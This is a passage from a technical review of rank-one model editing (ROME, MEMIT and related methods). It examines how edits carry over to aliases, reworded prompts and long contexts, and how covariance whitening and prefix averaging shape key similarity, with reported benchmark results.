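To determine how large the share has to be, Yan and colleagues use a set of lemmas that restate the question in terms of logits, the scores from which the model computes its word probabilities. They assume that the edited layer affects the prediction through a single attention layer. Let $w_{new}$ and $w_{old}$ be the output vectors of the new and old objects, let $W_V$ be the matrix that this attention layer applies to its input, and write $g = (w_{new} - w_{old})^{\top}W_V$. An edit that changes the MLP's output by $\Delta v$ then raises the new object's logit, relative to the old one's, by $g\,\Delta v$.

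At the edit key, this rise must exceed $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_1$ is the old object's lead before the edit and $\epsilon_2$ is the lead that the new object should have afterwards. Yan and colleagues equate a 90% probability with a lead of about 2.3. (With only two candidate words the exact figure is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and further competitors raise it.)

They then require the edit to work for every key $k_s$ that stands for the same subject and to leave alone every key $k_o$ that does not. This leads to a lower bound for equivalent keys and an upper bound for unrelated ones:

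$$k_s^{\top}C^{-1}k_* \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{\|g\|\,\|v_*\|}, \qquad |k_o^{\top}C^{-1}k_*| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w\|w-w_{new}\|\;\|W_V\|\;\|v_*\|}.$$

Here $\epsilon_3$ is the lead that the correct answer to the unrelated prompt has over the new object, and the maximum runs over the vocabulary.

Both bounds have the length of $v_*$ in the denominator, so a longer value lowers both the similarity that an alias needs and the similarity that an unrelated key can safely have. If an unrelated key is closer to $k_*$ than an alias is, lengthening the value cannot make the edit affect the alias more than the unrelated key. Yan and colleagues found that ROME's values in LLaMA-2-7B were much longer than the vectors they replaced.

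The two bounds differ in strength, although the paper presents both as conditions that a successful edit must meet. The lower bound follows from assuming that $v_*$ points in the most favourable direction. Within the model of the lemmas, an alias that falls short of it is therefore evidence of a problem, but the edit can still fail for an alias that meets it. The upper bound follows from assuming the least favourable direction, so exceeding it is only a warning, and an unrelated key can do so without harm.

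The derivation also leaves out several terms. When an equivalent key comes in, Yan and colleagues write the retrieved value as

$$(k_s^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)\,v_*,$$

while the full output is $Wk_s + \beta(v_* - Wk_*)$. Their expression lacks the old output $Wk_s$, the subtracted part $-\beta Wk_*$ and the denominator of $\beta$.

Without the denominator, the similarity has no fixed scale, since doubling $C$ halves it. This is easily repaired, and Yan and colleagues do divide by the subject's similarity to itself when they measure similarities. Restoring the other two terms changes the condition for an alias to

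$$\beta\; g\,(v_* - Wk_*) \;>\; \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2,$$

with $\epsilon_1$ now the old object's lead on the alias prompt before the edit. The conclusion that $\beta$ must exceed some threshold survives. The threshold now depends on the whole correction instead of on $v_*$ alone, and it differs between aliases because the model may be more certain of the old answer for one name than for another.

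The assumption of a single attention layer is harder to repair. ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which has 29 more layers above it, each with its own attention and MLP. Yan and colleagues argue that the path through one attention layer is the most direct and deserves particular focus. They also treat the attention weight on the subject as fixed and then drop it from the formula, even though a new value can change how strongly later layers attend to that token. The bounds show which quantities matter and in which direction, but they are not reliable as exact thresholds.

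One lemma leads to the more general claim that an edit adds to the memory without replacing anything. If the matrix already holds several key-value pairs for the same fact, under different wordings of the subject, a query with any of those keys returns a weighted sum of the old values plus some amount of the new one. Yan and colleagues describe the edit as a patch that counteracts the old knowledge but leaves it in place. They assume for this result that the edit is lossless, meaning the stored pairs keep their values, but acknowledge that no real edit is lossless.

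ROME's formula supports the claim for aliases but not for the edit key. At $k_*$ itself, the update replaces all of the old output $Wk_*$ with $v_*$. At an alias with $\beta = 0.3$, it subtracts only 30% of the old output and adds 30% of the new value. If the original matrix returned nearly the same vector for both names, about 70% of the old vector remains. ROME removes nothing outside the edited matrix, and the later attention heads that Xie and colleagues identified still carry the old answer.

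### A worked example of averaging

An invented example shows what averaging over prefixes should do to $\beta$. Suppose that in whitened coordinates a key is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the text before it. The edited name's vector $n$ has squared length 1. Each context vector has squared length 0.5 and is orthogonal to the name vectors and to every other context vector. The alias's vector has a dot product of 0.3 with $n$.

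Averaging the keys from $N$ prefixes keeps $n$ intact, because it is present every time. The context vectors are all different, so their average has a squared length of only $0.5/N$. The prefixed key then has a squared length of $1 + 0.5/N$. A test key for the same name in a new context has a dot product of 1 with it, and a test key for the alias has a dot product of 0.3. The shares are therefore

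$$\beta_{name} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5/N}, \qquad \beta_{alias} = \frac{0.3}{1 + 0.5/N}.$$

Suppose also that the old object's logit is 4 higher than the new object's before the edit, that the full correction raises the new object's logit by 10 relative to the old one's, and that a partial correction raises it proportionally. The edit then succeeds under the comparison rule if $\beta$ exceeds 0.4.

| Number of prefixes | β, same name in a new context | New object's lead | β, alias | New object's lead |
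|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 0.20 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.27 | −1.3 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 5.8 | 0.29 | −1.1 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.30 | −1.0 |

With one prefix, a third of the edit key's squared length comes from a context that won't recur. Averaging over more prefixes shrinks that part, and the first five give nearly three quarters of the possible gain. The edit fails on the alias with any number of prefixes, because averaging can't raise the alias's share of the edit above 0.3, its overlap with the name.

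In this example, averaging multiplies every share in the table's first row by the same factor, at most 1.5, but does not bring the alias closer to the name. An alias with an overlap between 0.4 and 0.6 would fail with one prefix and succeed with enough of them, so averaging can help aliases already near the threshold. It would also raise the share for an unrelated name with the same overlap by just as much, which would be damage.

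Testing an edit after the same prefixes that produced it is weak evidence of how it will work in new contexts. The share $\beta$ is linear in the test key, and $k_*$ is the mean of the sampled keys, so the average share over those keys is always exactly 1, however many there are and however they vary.

The example assumes that the sampled prefixes have nothing in common. ROME's prefixes are all short, generated by the model and followed by a full stop, so their context vectors may well share a component, which averaging would not remove. Suppose this shared component accounts for 0.25, or half, of each context vector's squared length. With 50 prefixes, the same name after a different kind of text then receives 0.80 of the edit instead of 0.99, and adding more prefixes of the same kind would not help.

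The shared component also makes the edit respond to the context. After a test prefix like the sampled ones, the alias would receive 0.44 and pass the threshold, although its overlap with the name is still 0.3. Even a name with no overlap would receive 0.20. A researcher who tested aliases only after short generated sentences would therefore overestimate how well the edit carries over to them.

Whitening gives some protection against this. Because $C$ is uncentred, a component that appears in most ordinary keys has a large mean square and shrinks in whitened coordinates. Whitening doesn't protect against features that are common among the sampled prefixes but rare in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from whole Wikipedia articles, where few tokens appear as early as a name that follows a five- or ten-token prefix. A component that marks an early position could therefore remain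 large.

Real contexts may also do more than add an independent vector. The model computes a key through attention and a nonlinear function, so a long paragraph could weaken the name's own contribution. If it reduced $n$ to $0.6n$, the share after that paragraph could not exceed 0.6, even with unlimited short prefixes. Text about a related subject might have a positive or negative component along $n$, which would raise or lower the share directly. The logits need not rise in proportion to $\beta$, because many nonlinear layers lie between the edit and the answer.

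The same arithmetic gives a better result if the average covers different names. Suppose the alias's vector also has a squared length of 1, and enough prefixes have removed the context part. The average of the two name vectors has a squared length of 0.65, and each name has a dot product of 0.65 with it, so both receive the full edit. A third name for the subject that overlaps by 0.3 with each of them would receive 0.46 of the edit, which is above the threshold, even though it was not in the average. A neighbouring subject with the same overlaps would also receive 0.46, because the key contains no label that separates an alias from a neighbour.

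"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" has some evidence on this kind of averaging, though from image generators. Users mark several places where a change should apply, such as the heads of different horses, and the method combines them into one update direction. Replacing church domes with trees changed 49% of the dome pixels when the direction came from several images and 40% when it came from one. The figures were 92% and 90% for turning domes into spires, and 84% and 82% for adding smiles to faces, where 78% of faces were smiling before any edit. A person chose those contexts as cases the edit should cover, whereas ROME's prefixes vary only the text around one fixed name.

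## Measurements of how keys change with context and name

The overlap of 0.3 between name and alias in the worked example is invented, but three research groups have measured how much real keys change with the text. Yan and colleagues gave each subject other names or put a long text before it. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares statements, questions and instructions about the same fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares edit prompts with reworded versions at different depths of the model.

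Yan and colleagues divided the whitened similarity of two keys by the subject key's whitened similarity to itself, which gives the same ratio as $\beta$. The other two groups used cosine similarity, which is the ordinary inner product of two keys divided by the product of their lengths, and does not involve $C$. Both metrics equal 1 when the keys are identical.

| Source | Model | What changed | Metric | Similarity |
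|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 5 | The name, or the order of its tokens | Whitened | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Yan and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 5 | 512 tokens of unrelated text | Whitened | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 8 | Statement, question or instruction | Cosine | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Statement, question or instruction | Cosine | Above 0.84 |
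| He and colleagues | GPT-J, layers 5 to 25 | Wording of the prompt | Cosine | About 0.80, falling to 0.50 |

### Other names and long contexts

Yan and colleagues used 100 facts from CounterFact. For each subject, they asked GPT-4o-mini for ten "rephrases representing the same entity" and also shuffled the subject's tokens into ten random orders. For the long context, they used a random 512-token passage from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They say they appended this passage to the prompt, but it must have come before the name, because text after the name can't change the key.

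Using other names and shuffling tokens lowered key similarity the most. The similarities were generally below 0.4, and some were no higher than those between randomly chosen keys. A shuffled name such as "ia Sloven" is not an alias, and its key comes from "Sloven" instead of "ia". The shuffling test therefore shows only how strongly the key depends on the order of the tokens and on which one comes last.

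The figure for other names probably includes some poor aliases, since few subjects have ten names in common use. It also combines names that keep the original last token, like "Republic of Slovenia", with names that end differently. Yan and colleagues plotted the keys for Slovenia in two dimensions. The long context moved the key slightly, while some of the other names had keys close to the original and others had keys far from it. A two-dimensional plot of keys with thousands of entries can hide large distances, but the spread suggests that aliases vary too much for a single number to describe how far they move the key.

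It is also unclear which keys the researchers compared. According to the main text, they compared each changed key with the original one, which would make the result a direct measurement of $\beta$. But according to the appendix, they took dot products between pairs of a subject's rephrased keys. The difference matters because the keys for two aliases can each be fairly close to the original key and still be far from each other. If two whitened keys of length 1 each overlap by 0.6 with the original, and have nothing else in common, they overlap with each other by only 0.36. Similarities below 0.4 between aliases could therefore occur even if an edit reaches each alias at 60% strength.

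In the same paper, ROME succeeded on about three in five of the renamed subjects, more than one might expect if nearly all of them received less than 40% of the edit. Either such a small share is often enough, perhaps because ROME's value vectors are so long, or the similarities to the original name are higher than reported.

Yan and colleagues do not report these similarities for edit keys averaged over several prefixes, so we can't tell from their figures whether averaging would raise them. There is room for improvement in long contexts, where a key can receive 0.2 of the edit after one passage and 0.9 after another, which means it depends heavily on something other than the name.

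### The same name in a different sentence

The key should stay the same when only the words after the name change, and measurements are consistent with this. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to write two facts into GPT-J, either about the same subject or about two different ones. When the facts shared a subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first fact survived less often than when the subjects differed. Dong and colleagues also found that the closer together the keys in a batch were on average, the fewer of its edits succeeded.

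Liu and colleagues also changed the words before the name. Their statements have the form "The CEO of Apple is", and the matching question is "Who is the CEO of Apple?". The instruction form is the question preceded by a request to answer without explanation. They used 200 samples from S2RKE, a dataset with several facts about each subject.

The keys of the three forms had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the Qwen model. Liu and colleagues found that keys for different subjects had an average similarity of about 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the high similarity between forms is unlikely to come from a large component shared by all keys. Most of what the keys of the three forms have in common must therefore come from the subject.

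### The argument about the covariance matrix

Liu and colleagues tried to explain a failure of MEMIT-Merge, Dong and colleagues' method for storing several facts about a subject in one shared value. The edited model often gives the new answer when it completes a statement but not when it answers an instruction. Because the keys for the two forms are so similar, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the inverse of $C$ enlarging the small difference between them.

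They define two quantities. The activation deviation is the distance between what the update adds for the reworded prompt and what it adds for the original one:

$$D = \|\Delta W\,(\tilde k - k_o)\|,$$

where $k_o$ is the key from the statement and $\tilde k$ is the key from the question or instruction. The tolerance radius, $R$, is the length of the random noise that the new value can absorb. To measure it, Liu and colleagues added noise of increasing length to the value until the model no longer gave the target a probability of at least 0.9 in roughly nine trials out of ten. They used the original statement as the prompt throughout. Their hypothesis is that an edit carries over to another wording only if $D \le R$.

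For several facts about one subject in the Qwen model, the average deviation was 26.1 and the average radius was 23.3. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, reduced the deviation to 17.4. The paper calls the effect of $C$ the covariance trap, and its own editing method, RoSE, uses the identity matrix instead.

$C^{-1}$ gives most weight to directions in which ordinary keys are small. In the two-entry example with $C = \mathrm{diag}(9,1)$ and $k_* = (1,1)$, a change of 0.1 in the first entry alters $\beta$ by 0.01, while the same change in the second entry alters it by 0.09. With the identity in place of $C$, either change would alter $\beta$ by 0.05. Whether $C$ makes $\beta$ more sensitive to a rewording therefore depends on the direction in which the rewording moves the key.

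Liu and colleagues' proof that it does so has a gap. They assume that the difference between the two keys, $\delta = \tilde k - k_o$, has a whitened similarity of about zero to the edited keys, and conclude that $D$ is roughly the length of $C^{-1}\delta$. But the update acts on $\delta$ only through that similarity. If the similarity were zero, $\beta$ would be 1 and the deviation would vanish, however large the entries of $C^{-1}$ were. The measured drop from 26.1 to 17.4 is better evidence than the proof.

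That drop also gives a rough idea of how much whitening lowers the similarity. If an update with one key and one value adds a correction $c$ for the original prompt, it adds $\beta c$ for the reworded one, so

$$D = |1-\beta|\,\|c\|.$$

If the identity replaces $C$ and the keys have equal length, $\beta$ equals the cosine, so a cosine of 0.9 puts $\beta$ 0.1 short of 1. If $c$ has the same length in both cases, the shortfall with $C$ is 26.1/17.4 times as large, or 0.15, so $\beta$ is about 0.85. These assumptions are crude, because changing $C$ can also change how strongly the edit takes effect. But a cosine of 0.9 probably does not correspond to a whitened similarity anywhere near the values below 0.4 that Yan and colleagues report.

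Comparing $D$ with $R$ is harder to justify. Liu and colleagues point out that both are lengths in the same space, but they concern different directions. The deviation in the formula above always runs along the correction, whereas the noise can point in any direction. The values in this Qwen model have 3,584 entries, so a random vector of length 23.3 typically has a component of only about 0.4 along any given direction. A value that still works under such noise might fail after losing 23.3 units of the correction. Conversely, a deviation longer than $R$ need not cause a failure, especially if it strengthens the correction.

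For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deviation was 2.6 with $C$ and 2.2 with the identity, while the radius was 1.7. Removing $C$ therefore reduced the deviation, but it still exceeded the radius, so the condition that is supposed to make the edit carry over was not met.

For single facts, the tolerance radius was far larger, at 92.9 in Qwen and 10.2 in Llama. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between facts. They compared the gradients, the directions in which the optimizer would move the shared value, and found that those for different facts about one subject were nearly at right angles. A value that has to work for several facts has less room for error. A single edit has no competing facts, and they think its value makes the model produce the new object almost whenever the subject appears.

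By this account, a single edit should easily still work at a deviation of 26.1, so it can't alone explain why single edits fail. "Republic of Slovenia" might produce a much larger deviation than a question about "Slovenia" does, but Liu and colleagues measured changes in wording, not in the subject's name.

### Keys at different depths

He and colleagues took the first 500 cases of MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require combining two or more facts, and compared the subject's key in the original edit prompt with its key in a rephrased version. In GPT-J, the average cosine similarity between the two keys fell steadily from roughly 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

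They also edited single layers with ROME and asked the model about the edited fact in a new wording. The edited fact was the first step of a two-step question in 240 cases and the second step in 359, but the accuracies below are for questions about the edited fact alone. The last two columns come from a separate test on 100 CounterFact facts, scored by the comparison rule.

| Edited layer | Reworded question, first-step fact | Reworded question, second-step fact | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase score |
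|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 79.7% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 72.1% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 52.6% | 97% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 28.1% | 94% | 73% |

He and colleagues infer that diverging keys partly cause the poorer results in higher layers. The CounterFact columns give this some support. An edit at layer 20 still works on its own prompt in 94% of cases, so failure to edit that layer does not fully explain the loss on paraphrases.

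A correlation across layers is weak evidence of a cause, though, because much else changes with depth. An edit at layer 20 of GPT-J leaves only seven layers to carry the new fact from the subject to the end of the prompt, and attention may already have copied the old fact there. A value that barely works for the edit prompt could then fail for another wording even if the key were identical. Comparing facts within one layer would be a better test, because if key changes cause the failures, the facts whose keys change most should fail most often. He et al. report only averages by layer.

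Their accuracy test also puts eight worked examples before each question to encourage a direct answer, so the subject appears after much more text than in a bare rephrased prompt. The similarities may therefore overstate how close the test keys were to the edit key.

Liu and colleagues found the same trend over a shorter range. From layer 7 to layer 11 of the Qwen model, the keys for the different forms moved slightly further apart and the activation deviation grew. They suggest that the lower layers have not yet added all the knowledge about the subject.

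A good layer for editing needs stable keys, but it also has to be late enough that its input already identifies the subject. The lowest layers have the most stable keys, yet Meng and colleagues' edits to GPT-2 XL transferred best to reworded prompts at layer 18.

### Why the reported similarities differ

Liu et al. and He et al. both kept the subject and changed the sentence around it. In the lower layers, which ROME and MEMIT usually edit, both found cosines between about 0.8 and 0.9. The remaining difference could come from the model, the layer or the prompts, and it is small compared with the difference from Yan et al.'s results for other names.

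That larger distance could come from the changed name or from the whitened metric that Yan and colleagues used. Their long-context test used the same model, layer and metric as their test with other names, yet many of its similarities were well above 0.4. The metric therefore can't explain the whole difference, and changing the name must usually alter the key more than changing the text before it does.

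The metric may still account for part of the difference between rewordings and aliases, since two keys with the same cosine to the edit key can receive very different shares of the edit. Rewordings may happen to move keys in directions that barely affect this share, while other names move them in directions that reduce it. Testing this would require computing both metrics for the same set of keys, which none of the three papers does for aliases and rewordings together.

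The length of the text matters too. The low end of Yan and colleagues' range, 0.2, comes from passages of 512 tokens, while a question or a short instruction adds at most a few dozen. ROME's sampled prefixes are shorter still. Keys therefore seem to move most in contexts unlike those over which ROME averages.

### Are the keys of different subjects orthogonal?

Liu and colleagues use the low similarity between subjects' keys to argue that editing does not need $C$. If an unrelated subject's key is orthogonal to the edit key, an update that uses the identity matrix in place of $C$ does not change the output for that subject. They found average cosines near zero between the keys of different subjects in layers 7 to 11 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in layers 15 and 17 of a 14-billion-parameter one.

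Hu and colleagues computed $\beta$ for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, and looked at the whole distribution instead of just the average. Most values and the mean were close to zero, but the distribution had a heavy tail, so a few pairs had far larger values than expected from a bell curve. Larger models within a family had more values near zero. Keys overlapped more in later layers than in earlier ones.

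One pair in the tail is "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", for which $\beta$ at layer 0 was above 0.95 in four models and 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a close relation between the two men, both native Russian speakers. But they found the same value of 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies.

The names in each pair have the same ending. GPT-J runs the attention and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token, and two names with the same last token must have identical keys there. These cases are weak evidence about layer 5, where ROME edits GPT-J and where the key can depend on the rest of the name. Hu and colleagues also report collisions between other pairs in later layers.

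The two papers' results for unwhitened keys seem to conflict. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between subjects' keys clustered around 90 degrees only after whitening. Liu and colleagues found nearly orthogonal unwhitened keys in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference is most likely due to layer depth, because Liu and colleagues measured the lower layers that MEMIT edits. Their case for dropping $C$ may hold in those layers but not in higher ones.

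Even in those lower layers, similar subjects can have similar keys although the average cosine is near zero. Liu and colleagues found a cosine of around 0.5 between "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". After they edited the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also said he released the iPhone 11. This happened both with MEMIT-Merge, which uses $C$, and with their own method, which doesn't. They describe this as a general limit of locate-then-edit methods.

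Yan and colleagues deliberately searched for such collisions in about 80 million tokens of Wikitext-103. They kept the ten keys with the highest whitened similarity to each CounterFact subject, excluding passages that contained the subject's token. For Michael Jordan, the best match was a passage about career assists in basketball that breaks off at "Kobe", the first name of Kobe Bryant. The BMW Z3 matched a rally report ending in "The Toyota Celica", and the American football player Emmitt Smith matched a list of baseball pitchers.

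Their scores, 3,898.8 for Michael Jordan and 8,469.9 for Emmitt Smith, are raw values of $k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. Yan and colleagues divided the other similarities in the paper by the subject's similarity to itself, but not these, so these scores don't give the share of an edit that would reach the other text.

These scores can be roughly converted to values of $\beta$. If $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary keys, the average similarity of an ordinary key to itself equals the number of entries in a key, which is 11,008 in LLaMA-2-7B. For a subject with that self-similarity, Michael Jordan's score would mean a $\beta$ of 0.35 and Emmitt Smith's a $\beta$ of 0.77. The true shares could be quite different, since the keys of names may not be typical of ordinary text. If they are roughly this size, the passage about Kobe Bryant would receive about the same share of an edit to Michael Jordan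 as many of the renamed subjects receive of their own edits.

These are the closest matches out of tens of millions of tokens, so they show that collisions exist but not that they are common. Yan and colleagues did not test whether editing the fact about Michael Jordan changes what the model says about Bryant. In their tests of ROME on the same model, 96.1% of related facts about other subjects stayed intact. Collisions strong enough to change an answer are evidently rare even among CounterFact's neighbouring facts, whose subjects share an attribute with the edited subject but often little else. Subjects with more in common, such as two phones from one product line, are a harder case.

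## Tests with aliases and differently tokenized names

According to Yan and colleagues' measurements of the keys, most other names for a subject receive less than 40% of an edit. Edited models' answers vary far more, with published success rates for ROME and MEMIT on aliases ranging from 22% to 100%. Two groups that tested ROME on the same model and benchmark got 53% and 100%. The rates depend heavily on where the aliases came from, whether the unedited model knew them, and how the researchers scored the answers.

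### Aliases in RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. One of its six tests, Subject Aliasing, checks whether the edit holds when the question uses another name for the subject. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson".

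The facts and aliases come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples and lists alternative names for each entry. Cohen and colleagues wrote one sentence template for each relation, such as "The date of birth of ... is", and used it for both edits and test questions. The alias question differs from the edit prompt only in the subject's name, so a failure can't be due to a new wording of the relation.

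RippleEdits has 2,000 edits about facts that were new to Wikidata in 2022 and 2023, 1,000 about random subjects, and 1,000 about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. The edits in the random and popular groups are false. On average, each edit comes with 1.8 alias questions in the recent group, 1.3 in the random group and 4.7 in the popular group.

Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues dropped every edit that failed on its own prompt. They also dropped every test question for which the unedited model had not produced the original object. A question about "Prince Roger Nelson" therefore counts only if the model could already answer it under that name. This second filter removed many questions. For GPT-2 XL, 33% of the questions in the random group and 71% in the popular group remained, and for LLaMA-7B the figures were 49% and 87%. (These shares cover all six tests, since the paper does not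 give them for aliases alone.)

The edited model then generated up to 20 tokens, and the answer counted as correct if it contained any name of the new object. The table gives the percentage of alias questions that the edited models answered correctly.

| Model | Method | Recent facts | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 86.8 | 94.9 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |
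| GPT-J | ROME | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 88.4 | 95.6 | 100 |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA-7B | ROME | 93.6 | 96.0 | 100 |

The columns for random and popular subjects are better evidence than the column for recent facts. A recent fact has no old object for the unedited model to recall, so it is unclear what the filter required there. If the filter kept questions that the model already answered with the "new" object, the model would have passed some of the tests without the edit.

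Even so, these scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that edits rarely reach other names. One possible explanation is that some aliases begin with the edited name. "Prince Roger Nelson" does, like "Mitsubishi Electric" in the earlier example, so the edit can apply in full at "Prince", whether or not it applies at "Nelson". Other aliases share no words with the edited name, but Cohen and colleagues do not report how many there were or how the models did on them.

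### Lower scores on the same benchmark

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) ran the alias test on 120 edits from the popular group. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested IKE, which puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt without changing any weights.

| Model | Method | Success on the edit prompt | Success on aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96% | 53% |
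| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-2 XL | IKE | 96% | 1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | ROME | 99% | 73% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MEMIT | 98% | 79% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | IKE | 93% | 5% |

Part of MEMIT's shortfall on aliases in GPT-2 XL comes from edits that failed altogether. Counting only successful edits could raise its alias score to 40% at most. The same correction barely changes ROME's score of 53%, whereas Cohen and colleagues found 100% for ROME in the same model.

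Their filter on prior knowledge probably explains some of this difference. It removed 29% of GPT-2 XL's questions about popular subjects. If it removed alias questions at the same rate, and the edited model would have failed all the removed questions, ROME's score without the filter would have been 71%, which still leaves 18 points unexplained. With 120 edits, chance alone could move the score by about nine points in either direction. Cao and colleagues also chose edits that came with multi-step questions, so their sample is not random, and a stricter scoring rule could account for more of the difference.

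IKE changes no weights, so its alias failures can't come from a mismatch with an edit key, yet the models failed on at least 95% of the aliases. Cohen and colleagues also tried an in-context method, with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact, and it passed every alias test in all three models they tried. Their scoring rule makes this easy, because the model can pass by repeating the new object from the prompt. Scores of 1% and 100% for two in-context methods on aliases from the same benchmark can't both measure how well models link the names. ROME's score of 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many aliases have keys close to the edit key.

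### Aliases in UniEdit

A larger benchmark, *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is also based on Wikidata and has 311,142 edits from 25 fields of knowledge. One edit prompt begins "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics) is a specialized branch of", and its alias question is what "Geotechnics" is a subclass of. Chen and colleagues tested ROME but not MEMIT. They also tested AlphaEdit, a later locate-then-edit method that restricts the update to directions that stored facts do not use.

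The paper shows the alias results only in a radar chart, without numerical values. It also reports a numerical generality score, which combines aliases with reworded prompts, reversed relations and multi-step questions.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | AlphaEdit | ROME, success on the edit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28.0% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-J | 33.0% | 45.3% | 43.9% | 99.0% |
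| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 75.8% |

The unedited models score so high because most questions count as correct if each token of the answer is among the model's five most probable tokens. Compared with the unedited models, ROME gained 8 points in GPT-2 XL, 12 in GPT-J and none in Llama-3.1-8B, where a quarter of its edits failed even on their own prompts. Aliases may not be the cause of these weak results. Chen and colleagues report that most methods did worse on questions that combined an alias with a reversed relation, an extra step and another name for the object than on questions that used only an alias.

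The mention of "geotechnics" in the edit prompt probably has little effect on ROME's key. If ROME takes "Geotechnical engineering" as the subject, it computes the key at a position before the bracketed words, so they can't affect it. Those words are, however, part of the input when ROME optimizes the value. An in-context method has an advantage on this test because the link between the two names is in the model's context whenever it answers.

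### Renamed and shuffled subjects, and long contexts

Yan and colleagues ran the most detailed robustness tests, editing 400 CounterFact facts one at a time in LLaMA-2-7B. They tested the edits with the same kinds of changes as in their key measurements (generated names, shuffled tokens and long passages of unrelated text). They scored the answers by the top-prediction rule, which is stricter than the rules in RippleEdits and UniEdit.

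The test questions are split into two halves because an adapter that changes the keys was trained on one half and tested on both. Without the adapter, ROME and MEMIT use neither half for training, so for them the halves are two samples of the same kind. The table gives results for both halves where they exist. R-ROME is a corrected version of ROME, and fluency measures how varied the generated text is.

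| Score | ROME | MEMIT | R-ROME | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt (%) | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Locality (%) | 96.1 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Paraphrase (%) | 63.8 | 71.9 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Fluency | 587.4 | 571.4 | 583.8 | 584.0 |
| Renamed subject (%) | 61.0 / 62.6 | 73.3 / 73.4 | 58.9 / 61.7 | 59.7 / 60.9 |
| Shuffled subject (%) | 13.0 / 13.7 | 30.0 / 32.0 | 14.7 / 16.1 | 16.3 / 16.5 |
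| Long context (%) | 89.8 / 89.8 | 92.3 / 94.3 | 89.5 / 90.7 | 83.7 / 83.0 |

The halves agree to within three points, so the results do not depend much on which generated names were in the sample. Renaming the subject lowers ROME's score by 39 points, about four times the drop from the long context.

MEMIT succeeded on about 12 points more of the renamed subjects than ROME, but its locality was about 5 points lower. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in the other two models they tested. ROME succeeded on 71.1% of renamed subjects and MEMIT on 84.0% in Mistral-7B, and the figures were 63.2% and 75.9% in Qwen2-7B. MEMIT's locality was again about 5 points lower. A stronger correction would produce this pattern because it strengthens the edit for both aliases and neighbouring subjects, so MEMIT's advantage isn't evidence that its keys represent the subject better.

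Results on zsRE, the question-answering dataset, were worse. In LLaMA-2-7B, ROME succeeded on 92.1% of the edit prompts, 44.4% of those with renamed subjects and 68.2% of those with a long context. The long context lowered success by 24 points instead of 10. MEMIT's success rate fell from 88.5% on the edit prompts to 53.7% with renamed subjects and 72.0% after long contexts.

Shuffling is only a stress test, since a shuffled name is no longer an alias, and an edit that carried over to it would arguably be too broad. Renaming and shuffling both reduced whitened similarity to below 0.4 in most cases, yet ROME succeeded more than four times as often on renamed subjects. Either renamed subjects have higher similarities than shuffled ones within that range, or the later layers use a partial edit more effectively when the subject is still recognizable.

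### Does a failed alias mean a mismatched key?

A failure on an alias is evidence of a key mismatch only if the alias is correct and the model has learned it. If a model has never connected "Holland" with "the Netherlands", it will answer as before about "Holland" after an edit to "the Netherlands". The two keys may well be far apart, but only because the model represents the names as different things, and no method of choosing the edit key could be expected to fix that.

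Cohen and colleagues control for part of this by requiring the unedited model to give the original object when prompted with the alias. This excludes names the model knew nothing about. But the model may still not link the two names, because it could have learned the same fact separately for each, or guessed. For example, a model can guess "Europe" for "Republic of Slovenia" without knowing that this name and "Slovenia" refer to the same country.

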